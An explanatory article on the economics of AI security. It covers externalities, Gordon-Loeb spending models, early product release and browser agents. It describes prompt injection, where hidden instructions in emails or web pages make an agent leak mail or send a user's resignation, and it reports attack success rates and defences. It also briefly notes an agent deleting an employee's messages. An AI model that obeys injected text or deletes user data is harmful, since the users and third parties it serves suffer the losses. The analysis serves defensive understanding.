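# Misaligned incentives for securing AI systems among companies, customers and researchers

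## What does it mean to secure an AI system, and whose incentives matter?

Securing an AI system means keeping attackers from stealing it, tampering with it or turning it against the people who rely on it. Much of that work is hardening, which makes a system more difficult to attack without adding features or capabilities. AI systems are often less secure than they could be, partly for economic reasons, and they can stay that way even when companies, customers and researchers each act sensibly. A company spends time and money to harden its product, but customers and third parties bear some of the losses from a breach. Customers can rarely tell a secure product from an insecure one before they buy. Researchers tend to earn more for a new capability or a new attack than for a lasting defence.

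### What there is to protect

Some parts of an AI system never leave the developer. A frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, holds the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts the cost of training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, an expense that anyone who copies the weights avoids. The thief can run the model without the lab's filters and cheaply retrain it until it stops refusing requests, as people already do with models whose weights are public. RAND, a US research institute, grades the protection of weights from SL1, which can stop amateurs, to SL5, which can stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The lab also keeps training data on its research systems, and an intruder who alters that data may be able to make the finished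 model misbehave.

An attacker can copy part of a model's ability without breaking in, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. Rescorla cites more than 3 million such exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That many exchanges are easy to miss in a large provider's traffic. OpenAI was reportedly serving over 2 billion queries a day in 2025.

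Once the model is on sale, it becomes a target itself, especially when it works as an AI agent, a system that takes actions through tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Ordinary software around the model, called the wrapper, sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either an answer or structured text that names a tool. If it names a tool, the wrapper runs that tool and sends the result back to the model without notifying the user, and this repeats until the model produces an answer. The result may be a web page or an email that a stranger wrote. If the stranger hid instructions in it, the model may follow them instead of the user's, an attack known as prompt injection. Rescorla gives the example of an agent that summarises an email and, as a result, leaks the user's mail.

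The damage then depends on what the agent can access. Users give agents their passwords, card numbers and files, and a successful attacker can use all of them. The provider's servers also store private information. People tell chatbots medical and financial details that they might keep from other online services, and they have no real way to check whether the provider has misused or leaked those details.

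The December 2025 draft of the *Cyber AI Profile* from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes securing AI systems from using AI to defend computers and from withstanding attacks that criminals carry out with AI. For example, a hospital that buys a model to spot intruders on its network is using AI for defence, while preventing intruders from tampering with that model is part of AI security.

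Preventing harmful output in general is a broader task than security. Rescorla uses "safety" for cases where nobody involved is malicious and "security" for cases where somebody is. When an agent started deleting a Meta employee's messages with no attacker involved, that was a safety failure. It would have been a security failure if an attacker had caused the deletion by hiding an instruction in an email. The distinction is blurry because both kinds of failure come from the unpredictability of AI models, and because some users get around a model's refusals without knowing that they are breaking a rule. But an attacker chooses the input, so a model that misbehaves once in a million ordinary conversations may misbehave nearly every time for someone who has found the right words.

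### Who can fix what, and who pays

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, divides an AI system's stakeholders into developers, system operators, data custodians, end users and "affected entities", who may never interact with the system. One organisation can hold several of these roles. To analyse incentives, it helps to split the groups slightly differently and add the researchers who find flaws and design defences.

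| Party | What it can fix | What it stands to lose in a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Protection of weights and research systems; the model's resistance to hostile input; limits on access | The commercial value of its model, some customers, some reputation |
| Firm that builds on the lab's model | The tools and permissions its product gives the model; logs; updates | Customers, repair costs, any damages it has to pay |
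| Business customer | Which product it buys; which data and accounts it connects | Its own data, money and working time, and often its clients' data |
| End user | What to type in and which permissions to grant | Private messages, money, control of accounts |
| Third party | Almost nothing | Whatever the attacker takes or breaks |
| Researcher | Undiscovered flaws; missing defences | Almost nothing |

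The lab has the most power to prevent a breach and the third party has almost none, though the third party may suffer the worst harm.

The ETSI standard gives most of the duties to developers and operators, which fits their power to act, but others can still bear the losses. Operators may weigh the cost of a control against their own "corporate risk tolerance", which can allow a good deal of risk that falls on others. When developers find a threat they cannot resolve, they must tell the operators, who must tell the end users. A business with a security team can use such a warning, but a private person can usually reduce the risk only by giving up the product. The standard recommends helping third parties after an incident but does not require it.

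### Four ways incentives go wrong

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. If thieves copy a lab's weights and use the model to defraud pensioners, the pensioners' losses don't appear in the lab's accounts. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (2020), in the textbook chapter *Economics*, compares insecurity to air pollution, because whoever connects an insecure machine to the internet does not bear the full consequences. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) extends the idea to agents that harm other firms, using the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as its example. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), companies keep the immediate savings from unverified AI, while "security debt" builds up for later or for society at large. According to the *International AI Safety Report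 2026*, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace.

Externalities can also be benefits. Everyone gains from published research, such as a defence against prompt injection, so the researcher captures only part of its value. Anderson cites an estimate that society does about a quarter of the research it ideally would.

Information asymmetry means that one side of a deal knows more about quality than the other. A firm choosing between two email agents cannot see how often attacks using hidden instructions succeed against each one, though the vendors may have tested this. Buyers who cannot compare security have no reason to pay extra for it. This can create a market for lemons, in which good products leave the market because they cannot sell at a price that covers their cost. The problem can be worse for software because, as Anderson and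 Moore point out in *The Economics of Information Security*, often even the vendor does not know how secure its product is. This is more likely with AI models because they are unpredictable.

Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else bears the loss. A company whose contracts leave customers to pay for an agent's mistakes has less reason to test the agent before release. Moral hazard is more likely when others can't see how much care someone takes, as when an insurer can't see how a policyholder drives.

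In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if everyone acted, but each party does better by leaving the work to others. Every lab would benefit from a sound defence against prompt injection, yet each saves money if a rival pays for the research and publishes it. The severity of the problem depends on how individual efforts combine. Anderson and Moore describe a model by the economist Hal Varian in which security can depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, as in testing for flaws. The party with the most to gain per dollar then does the work, and the others free ride. Where security depends on the weakest link, the party with the least to gain per dollar determines how secure everyone is, and every new participant makes the system less reliable. An agent connected to ten outside services is closer to the weakest-link case.

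### Cash machines and the start of security economics

Security economics, the study of how incentives shape the protection of computers, grew out of a puzzle about banks. Anderson had investigated disputed cash-machine withdrawals in the early 1990s and could not see why US banks spent less on security than British banks while bearing more of the cost of fraud. In *Security Economics* (2012), his history of the field, he recalls that when he met Varian in May 2000, Varian suggested that British banks had grown careless because the law shielded them from the losses, an example of moral hazard.

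Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*, presented in December 2001, argued that insecurity is "at least as much due to perverse incentives" as to inadequate technical measures. The common view at the time was that better technical measures would solve the problem. Anderson argued that trouble follows when the party able to protect a system is not the party who suffers when it fails. In an example he borrowed from Varian, a computer owner might spend $100 on antivirus software to protect the machine, but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals from using it to attack Amazon or Microsoft. The evidence for Anderson's claim consists of cases and economic models, and the best-known case is the banks.

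Most cash machines ran variants of the same IBM design, but the rules for disputed withdrawals differed by country. In the United States, Dorothy Judd denied making withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account, and the bank said its systems were infallible. According to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*, the judge held that this put "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. After that, a US bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless it could prove attempted fraud. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks told customers who complained that they were lying, mistaken or the victims of a friend or relative.

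US banks carried the burden, yet they spent less on security than British banks did. They also suffered much less fraud. British banks bought hardware security modules, in effect computers in safes that guard customers' PINs, while most US banks encrypted PINs in software. Anderson concluded that British banks bought the modules for due diligence, so that they had something to point to when they fought a customer's claim. US banks could gain only the actual security benefit and mostly saw no point in paying for it. In areas such as New York and Los Angeles, where the risk was higher, they used cameras to settle disputes. British bankers warned that a duty to refund would bring an avalanche of false claims, but in the United States such claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year.

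Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* explains how carelessness arose inside the banks. Staff could steal cards and PINs with little fear of discovery, because the bank would blame the customer. Without central records of complaints, managers could not see patterns of fraud. Under pressure from a lawsuit, the official British estimate of the error rate rose from two in three million transactions to one in 34,000. Anderson's guess was one in 10,000.

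Anderson drew on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, victims' statements and published work, and he was advising plaintiffs against British banks at the time. This was not a controlled experiment, and the countries differed in more than their rules of proof. Still, the mechanism is specific enough to look for elsewhere. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that incentives in AI safety can be structured like those in information security. In a dispute over an AI agent, for example, a customer who denies having authorised a payment may have to argue with a company that holds all the logs.

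### Bad incentives or an unsolved problem?

Incentives cannot explain every weakness in AI systems, because some weaknesses have no known fix. Rescorla writes that there is no known way to secure AI agents completely, because any input from a third party can make a model's behaviour untrustworthy. The best current practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do. ETSI likewise expects a higher level of risk to remain in AI systems after operators apply their controls. Even a company with perfect incentives would have to choose between selling an agent that attackers can sometimes hijack and not selling one.

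Anderson's founding 2001 paper includes a technical argument that attackers have the advantage. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each found on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds one bug (1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000). A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds 10,000, so even with 10,000 times the effort, the defender has only about a 1 in 100 chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, a slip that understates his case.) He saw possible solutions, such as a new compiler that removes a whole class of bugs, or a security-critical core small enough to test thoroughly. But he thought the small core was unlikely to arrive soon, because it would make life harder for the application developers whom platform companies need to attract.

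The surest way to tell the two explanations apart is to keep the technology the same and change who pays for failures. If security improves when liability shifts, incentives were part of the problem. If the party with the most to lose fails as badly as everyone else, probably nobody knows how to do better. The cash-machine comparison comes close to this test because similar machines operated under different burdens of proof.

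Some breaches could have been stopped by a known precaution that cost less than the total losses it could be expected to prevent for everyone affected. If the company skipped that precaution because its own share of those losses was small, incentives caused the failure. Most of the bank frauds in Anderson's survey could have been prevented by such precautions, because they came from implementation errors and management failures. Only two of the more sophisticated technical attacks he described had led to losses.

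Suppose a prompt injection makes an email agent send the contents of a mailbox to a stranger. No one has solved models' vulnerability to hidden instructions, but ETSI already requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions its function needs. If the agent's job was to sort mail and it could also send mail, someone granted an unnecessary permission, and the question is what that person or company stood to lose. If the agent had to send mail to be useful, and its operator had limited the recipients as far as the work allowed, the unsolved technical problem is the more likely cause. Incentives may still play a part in that case, since a problem can stay unsolved for years because few people earn anything by working on it.

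## How much would a profit-seeking company spend on security?

A company that cares only about profit will harden its product only as long as each additional dollar spent reduces its expected losses by more than a dollar. How much it spends depends on how likely a breach is, how much of the damage it would bear, and how quickly spending reduces the risk. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) turns this reasoning into a model for calculating the amount, which can also show how far that amount falls short when others bear most of the loss.

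### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model covers one set of information, such as a customer database. With its present protection, the database has a probability v of suffering a breach, and a breach would cost the company L dollars, so the company expects to lose vL. If it spends z dollars on security, the probability falls to S(z, v). The company then chooses the z that makes its expected net gain as large as possible:

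(v − S(z, v))L − z

Gordon and Loeb put three conditions on S, the probability of a breach. First, information with no vulnerability stays safe however much the company spends. Second, if the company spends nothing, the risk stays the same. Third, more spending always lowers the risk, but by less and less, so that it approaches zero without reaching it. The third condition makes sense if engineers fix the cheapest and most serious flaws first.

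A simple function that meets these conditions is

S = v / (az + 1)

where a measures how productive the spending is. If a is one per million dollars, the first million halves the risk and the second brings it down to a third of its original level. The net gain peaks where one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss:

vaL / (az + 1)² = 1

Solving for z gives the best level of spending:

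z = (√(vaL) − 1) / a

If vaL is 1 or less, even the first dollar does not earn back more than it cost, and the company spends nothing.

### A company that bears a ninth of the loss

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that reads and answers email. The agent has a 40% chance of a serious breach in the coming year, so v is 0.4, and a is one per million dollars. A breach would cost the company L = $10 million in repairs, refunds and lost customers. Then vaL is 4, its square root is 2, and the company spends $1 million. This lowers the breach probability to 0.2 and the company's expected loss from $4 million to $2 million. Spending a second million would reduce the expected loss by only about $670,000, so the company doesn't spend it.

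Suppose the breach would also cost customers and their correspondents $80 million, bringing the total loss to $90 million. With that figure for L, vaL is 36, the best amount to spend is $5 million, and the breach probability falls to about 0.07.

| | The company's choice | The best choice for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardening | $1 million | $5 million |
| Breach probability | 0.20 | 0.07 |
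| Expected loss to the company | $2 million | $0.7 million |
| Expected loss to others | $16 million | $5.3 million |
| Total expected cost | $19 million | $11 million |

Raising security spending from $1 million to $5 million would leave the company about $2.7 million worse off and everyone else about $10.7 million better off. A company can underspend in this way even if everyone there is careful and well informed. With this function, the breach probability the company accepts is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss it bears, so a company that bears a ninth of the loss accepts three times the probability that is best overall. If the law made it pay the full $90 million, spending $5 million would be its most profitable choice.

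*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a guide to using Gordon and Loeb's model, explains that they later added the losses that a company's breaches cause to others. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that these externalities may lead private firms to rationally underinvest in security.

The example also shows how bad incentives and hard technical problems can add to each other. Suppose hardening were a quarter as productive, which may be closer to the truth for defences against prompt injection. The company's first dollar would then save it only one dollar, so it would have no reason to spend anything, and the breach probability would stay at 0.4. The spending that minimises the total expected cost to everyone would rise to $8 million, and would cut that cost from $36 million to $20 million.

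### The 37% rule and its exceptions

In the example, the company spends a quarter of the $4 million it expects to lose, which is the largest share worth spending under this function. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two families of functions, the optimal spending stays below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. They left open whether this limit held for every function that met their conditions.

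Gordon and Loeb's limit on security spending, about 37% of the expected loss, does not hold in general. Kjell Hausken found the first counterexamples, but he changed the model's assumptions considerably, for instance by letting the risk fall along an S-shaped curve. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson kept the original conditions and still found functions for which a company should spend almost 50% of its expected loss. When he relaxed a technical condition on the smoothness of the curve, the share could come arbitrarily close to 100%. In his examples, a fixed sum removes the threat completely. In the extreme case, each dollar up to that sum reduces the risk by about the same amount, so if the sum is slightly less than the expected loss, the company should spend nearly as much as it expects to lose.

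Later mathematical work cited in *Investing in Cybersecurity* extended the 37% rule to a large class of functions, so the rule remains a reasonable first guess where returns diminish steadily. Some AI controls probably don't follow that pattern. For example, blocking a company's email agent from writing to outside addresses closes one route for stolen data at a roughly fixed cost. Training a model to ignore hidden instructions looks more like a case of steadily diminishing returns.

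Gordon and Loeb also found that it is not always worth spending the most on the most vulnerable information, because it may be too expensive to protect. Suppose L stays at $10 million and a at one per million dollars in their second family of functions, S = v^(az + 1). With a 40% chance of a breach, the company spends about $1.4 million. With a 90% chance it spends nothing, because the first dollar would save only about 95 cents. A company that spends nothing on securing its most exposed product may therefore be making the right financial choice, at least if only its own losses are counted.

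### When one company builds the model and others sell it

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a single company decides how much to spend on security. Many AI products involve at least two companies, a provider that trains the model and a firm that builds something on it, and either can make the product safer. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy of Sofia University models one provider and several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the agencies money, and safety training makes them rarer. Tsoy's formula for accident costs has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's functions.

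First the provider decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model. Next, the firms add training of their own, and finally they compete for customers.

In the main version of the model, the provider bears none of the accident costs. It gains from safety only because firms will pay more for a safer AI model. But it has already spent the money on training when bargaining starts, and the firms keep part of the gain. Suppose the provider captures half the gain through subscription fees, the benefit of its training grows with the square root of the amount, and the firms still do some training of their own. The provider will then do only a quarter of the training that would maximise the whole industry's profit. Together the firms would be willing to pay for more, but they have no way to do so because they bargain separately,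 which Tsoy identifies as a collective action problem.

If a provider puts less effort into safety, the final product may be just as safe, because firms that train the model further raise its safety to the level that suits them. The loss is then duplicated work, because every travel agency pays for training that the provider could have done once for all of them. If the firms do no training of their own, the provider's choice determines how safe the product is.

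Competition pushes firms the other way, toward more safety training. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from its rivals. The firm gains from this, but for the industry as a whole, sales only move from one firm to another. Tsoy's formulas imply that, with four firms whose products are halfway between unrelated and identical, a dollar off accident costs is worth twice as much to the firm that saves it as to the industry. If accident costs fall in inverse proportion to training, each firm then aims for about 41% more safety training than would maximise industry profit.

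That may still not be enough. With the same four firms, the level that is best for firms and customers together is higher than the one the firms choose, and this calculation leaves out direct harm to customers from accidents. Adding competitors does not reliably help, because competition also lowers profits and therefore the return on safety. In the model, each firm's target falls as the number of firms grows, although the provider has more reason to invest when more firms use its AI model.

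Tsoy then adds minimum standards. If a regulator sets a standard for the finished product below the level firms already reach, nothing changes. A higher standard makes the firms do more, and the provider never does less. If the standard applies to the provider's model instead, firms may cut back their own training, but total training does not fall. A moderate standard for the provider can raise industry profit, because it secures shared training that was not funded under separate bargaining. A very strict one reduces profits, and firms may decline to use the model or the provider may leave the market.

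These results assume perfect enforcement. They also differ from those of an earlier model by Benjamin Laufer and colleagues, in which weak regulation could reduce safety. That model has one firm and treats costs and bargaining differently, so whether weak regulation raises or lowers safety seems to depend on details that nobody has measured. The number of providers matters less. Tsoy argues that if switching is costly, competing providers would charge lower fees but invest the same amount.

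Tsoy models ordinary accidents, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic ones. The bargaining argument should also apply to security wherever a breach costs the downstream firm money and the provider could have made it less likely. That covers a model's resistance to prompt injection but not theft of the provider's weights, since downstream firms bear little of the direct loss and can do nothing to prevent it. The argument about competition applies less well to security because it depends on failures raising a firm's costs. Customers often complain to the firm about a chatbot's bad advice, but if a thief quietly copies a mailbox, the firm may never lose any money.

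### Attackers who respond to defences

In both models, risk falls along a fixed curve as spending rises, as if an attack were a kind of bad weather. Real attackers look at the defences and decide whether to bother. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, build that decision in. The company moves first and pays for two abilities: finding flaws before attackers do, and repairing the system quickly after a break-in. The attacker sees both and chooses how much effort to put into searching for a flaw. The attacker gives up if

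discovery rate × repair rate ≥ value of access × search productivity ÷ cost of search

where the value of access is what the attacker earns for each unit of time inside the system.

Majumdar and Chavan illustrate this with invented numbers. Both rates start at 1 and the right-hand side is 4, so the chance of a break-in is one half. The company loses 8 for each unit of time that the attacker is inside. If better discovery costs 1.5 per unit and faster repair costs 2, the company buys a little of each, and the chance of a break-in falls to a third. The company could deter the attacker completely, but by their formula that would be worth the price only if the loss were at least 12. If outsiders lose another 4, the total loss reaches 12 and deterrence is worthwhile for everyone together, but the company ignores the outsiders' loss and tolerates the attacks.

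Cheaper attacks change how the company spends its security budget. In another example, the company deters the attacker entirely when a unit of search effort costs 0.6. When the cost falls to 0.125, the company spends nothing extra on discovery and puts all its new money into faster repair, and the attacker gets in about 73% of the time. Relying on faster repair is sensible for a hijacked agent, which the company can shut off, but it would protect model weights poorly because the thief keeps the copy.

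The paper also casts doubt on the assumption that enough money brings the risk close to zero. Testing and repair will eventually block every attack in a fixed, finite set, provided that testers keep finding the remaining ones and later updates don't undo earlier repairs. But the set grows when models accept longer inputs or gain new tools, so there can always be some attack that still works.

*Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* adds a "weakest target" game, in which the attacker chooses the victim with the least protection. A company facing such an attacker can profit from being slightly harder to attack than its neighbours, even if its spending only diverts the attack to one of them.

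### Numbers that nobody has

To use the Gordon-Loeb formula, a company needs to know v, L and the shape of S. *Investing in Cybersecurity* suggests sorting information into a grid by value and vulnerability, then increasing spending in steps, but says there is no absolute procedure for determining how productive the next million will be. The formula's answer is sensitive to errors in these estimates. If the company with the email agent puts the chance of a breach at 10% instead of the true 40%, vaL drops from 4 to 1 and the company spends nothing. Its own expected cost rises from $3 million to $4 million, and the expected cost to everyone rises from $19 million to $36 million.

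Companies are slow to correct these guesses from experience, because a successful investment produces no visible result. In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson asks how anyone should measure a loss that never occurred. He knew of one empirical test of the functions, which used Japanese data on email viruses. It favoured Gordon and Loeb's second family over their first but did not test any others, and he considered the evidence remote. An AI company has even less evidence to use, since its product and the attacks on it can both change within months. The models also include the money spent on hardening but not the time it takes, and a late launch may cost a company more than the engineers do.

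### Security that depends on other people

A company's own spending may not determine its risk. Besides the total-effort and weakest-link cases, Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes a "best shot" case, in which only the greatest effort counts. Anderson and Moore give the example of a city that needs only one successful interception to stop a missile.

In the email example, the outcome depends heavily on which case applies. Suppose the company shares a system with a smaller firm, and a breach would cost the company $10 million and the smaller firm $3.6 million. On its own, the company would spend $1 million on security and the smaller firm would spend $200,000. If the breach probability depends on their total spending, the company still spends $1 million and the smaller firm spends nothing, because it already has more protection than it would have bought. If the probability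 depends on whichever of them spends less, neither will spend more than $200,000, because spending more than the other doesn't reduce the probability. The breach probability is then at least 0.33, even though the company was willing to pay to reduce it to 0.2.

AI agents often depend on several such partners. If an agent connects to ten services, each with an independent 2% chance of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. The company selling the agent cannot lower that figure much by working on its own code, so it may do better to pay to improve a partner's security. In the weakest-link example, the first extra dollar spent at each of the two firms would save the larger company about $2.80 in expected losses, so it would gain even if it paid both dollars itself.

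## Why do AI products go on sale before they are hardened?

Hardening takes time as well as money, and by the time a company has secured its product, customers may have already settled on a rival. In many software markets, it is more profitable to launch with flaws and fix them later. AI companies have the same incentive, but nobody knows how to fully fix some flaws, especially prompt injection.

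### Why being early pays

In a 2001 paper, Anderson traced the rush to market to three features of information markets. A product is worth more to each user when more people use it. The first copy may cost millions to make while later copies cost almost nothing, so competition on price alone drives revenue towards zero. Switching to another product takes money and effort, so users tend to stay with the one they have. All three features favour a market with one dominant firm, which makes entering early very valuable.

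A firm that wants to dominate its market also needs other companies to build on its product. Once developers believed that the PC would outsell the Mac, they wrote software for the PC first, and the extra programs attracted more buyers. Security can discourage developers by making their work harder, which is how Anderson explained the lack of security in Windows 95 and 98.

Security consultants complained about clients who wanted only as much protection as could be added in one week for $10,000. Anderson attributed this only partly to stupid management. He called the policy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets with network effects.

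This case for releasing early seems stronger for agents than for plain chatbots. A chatbot does not become much more useful when more people use it, but companies that make tools for agents will probably support the most popular ones first. A firm that has connected an agent to its mail, calendar and internal systems would also have to redo that work to change supplier. However, a hijacked agent can do more damage than a hijacked chatbot.

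### Selling first and fixing later

Launching early is more attractive when repairs are cheap. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software firm that weighs an early, buggy release against the cost of fixing the product later. A patch costs about the same to write however many people install it. A $1 million patch costs $100 per customer for a firm with 10,000 customers, but $1 per customer for a firm with a million. The firm therefore gains by selling first and patching once its market has grown. A carmaker doesn't have this advantage, because recalling twice as many cars costs roughly twice as much.

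The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* compares a software monopolist with a monopolist that sells physical goods and has similar costs. The software firm releases a product with more bugs but invests more in support afterwards. Even so, it releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, which seems to contradict the usual complaint that software companies rush. The firm probably has less reason to hurry than its customers do, because they get much of the benefit of having the software sooner. In this model, an early release with bugs is not a sign of market failure.

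Competition brings the release forward. When Arora and colleagues added a second firm to their model, the firm that offered customers more value always entered earlier than a monopolist would. Its product had more bugs at first, but customers could use it sooner and got better support. Frontier labs compete with each other, so this version of the model is closer to their situation. Harm to third parties makes bugs worse for society without giving the firm a reason to wait.

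Most AI companies also run their products on their own servers. *Patching the Cloud* explains that a vendor that does this bears a larger share of the cost of defects than one that sells copies for customers to run. The vendor can also update every customer at once, which makes it even easier to fix defects after release.

### The price of a month

Suppose a company has an email agent ready to sell and finds a flaw that would take a month to fix. Launching a month late would cost it $8 million in profit. It expects that if it launched now and patched the flaw a month later, attackers would do $12 million of damage in the meantime, and the company would bear $2 million of that.

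| | Launch now | Wait a month |
|---|---|---|
| Company's lost profit | $0 | $8 million |
| Damage the company bears | $2 million | $0 |
| Damage others bear | $10 million | $0 |
| Total cost to the company | $2 million | $8 million |
| Total cost to everyone | $12 million | $8 million |

The company launches because waiting would leave it $6 million worse off. But waiting would leave everyone together $4 million better off, not counting what customers gain from an extra month's use.

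A delay costs society less than the $8 million the company loses, because some of the lost sales go to rivals. If rivals pick up $5 million of the profit, the delay costs all the companies together $3 million. But if the rivals' agents have the same flaw, five-eighths of the damage still happens, and waiting prevents only $4.5 million of it. A company that waits alone then loses $8 million, while everyone together, including that company, ends up $1.5 million better off.

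If all the companies waited, none would lose sales to another. Each would lose $3 million and prevent the $12 million of damage from its own product. Each would still prefer to launch, because it bears only $2 million of that damage. A company would have to bear more than a quarter of the damage to profit from a joint delay, and more than two-thirds to profit from waiting alone.

### A fix that may never be complete

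The example assumes that a month's work removes the flaw. Correcting a faulty line of code stops the attack that relied on it, but retraining a model on attacks similar to a successful prompt injection only makes them less likely to succeed.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) predicts that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams that target people. An agent may encounter hostile instructions in emails, calendar invitations, shared documents and any web page. Anthropic also lists advertisements and the scripts that load with a page, and notes that a browser agent can do many things an attacker would want, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

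Suppose a month's work on the email agent would prevent only a quarter of the damage. Waiting would save $3 million in total, including $500,000 for the company, but the company would lose $8 million in profit. A month's delay no longer looks worthwhile even when everyone's losses are counted, unless most of the lost sales would go to rivals. The more important decision becomes whether to sell an agent with that much access at all, because the remaining damage continues for as long as the product is on sale.

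Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, draws a similar distinction for browser agents. Vendors can fix ordinary software bugs, but no patch changes the authority the agent has while it works. Borah counts two clean rounds of patches in 2026 and finds no reduction in exposure.

### Two browser agents

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" at launch. Stuckey said OpenAI wanted people eventually to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Before the launch, OpenAI attacked its own product in tests, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added overlapping safeguards, including systems to detect and block attacks.

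Two months later OpenAI shipped a security update because its automated attacker had found a new class of successful attacks. The attacker is a language model that learns by trial and error. It proposes an injection, tests it against a simulation of the agent, and revises it several times. It also has access to the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI hides from outsiders. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in an email planted in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

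OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks and sent the update to all Atlas users, which broadly fits the sell-first model. It acknowledged that the agent gives attackers more opportunities and described this as a trade-off for the agent's power. It also advised users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, review its confirmation requests and give it narrow instructions, which leaves part of the protection to users.

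The December post gives no success rate for attacks on Atlas. OpenAI has said that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5, a model four months older, on a benchmark of direct prompt injection (The Hacker News, 2026). It describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic was slower to release a similar product. In August 2025 it offered a browser agent based on its Claude models to 1,000 subscribers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s new Claude extension runs in Google Chrome*. By default, the agent could not open financial, adult or pirate sites, and it asked permission before risky actions. Anthropic said it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release, as eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reported. Its safeguards had cut the success rate of test attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025)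 called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine how such agents could sensibly be released without completely reliable protection.

The general release came the next year. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says better defences gave the company the confidence to offer the agent on every paid plan. The agent can now act without asking for approval each time. Software probes scan what it reads for hidden instructions, and a separate model, called a classifier, checks each action against the user's request and labels it safe or unsafe.

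| Anthropic's test | Model | Attack success without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2025 | Claude at the time of the pilot | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (best safeguards of November 2025) |
| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Fable 5 | Not reported | 0.3% |

These figures are good evidence that much of the fixing can come later. They also show that defences can become outdated quickly. The best safeguards of November 2025 barely helped Opus 4.5 against the attacks professional testers were using in 2026.

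The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with both safeguards on. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. It could be higher for real attackers, who don't choose their attacks at random.

The same article reports a 2.0% failure rate for Opus 5 on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, which gives an attacker 15 tries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports 4.8% for Opus 5, on a version of the test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Fable 5.1's failure rate was 1.0%. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection. The system card warns that fixed sets of known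 attacks can create a false sense of security.

Anthropic does less well on other tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and adapts attacks its researchers found in real use. Attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.2, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 4.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both companies have a stake in the results, since PromptArmor sells AI security and benefits when success rates look high, whereas Anthropic benefits when they look low. But the tests use different tasks and attacks, so both sets of results may be right.

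Even a low success rate can matter, because an attacker can send the same email to any number of people. In Gray Swan's test, single attempts to attack Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. At that rate, an email sent to a million inboxes, each read by a Fable 5.1 agent, would hijack about 1,000 agents.

### What protection costs every day

A delayed launch costs a company once. Safeguards cost something on every request for as long as the product is on sale.

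Filters and monitoring use computing power because they have to run alongside the model. To stop people from using Opus 5 for hacking, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and passes only what the probe flags to a second language model. This should cost less than running the second model on all traffic.

An agent that must wait for a check before each action works more slowly. If a check takes half a second and a task needs 40 actions, the user waits an extra 20 seconds.

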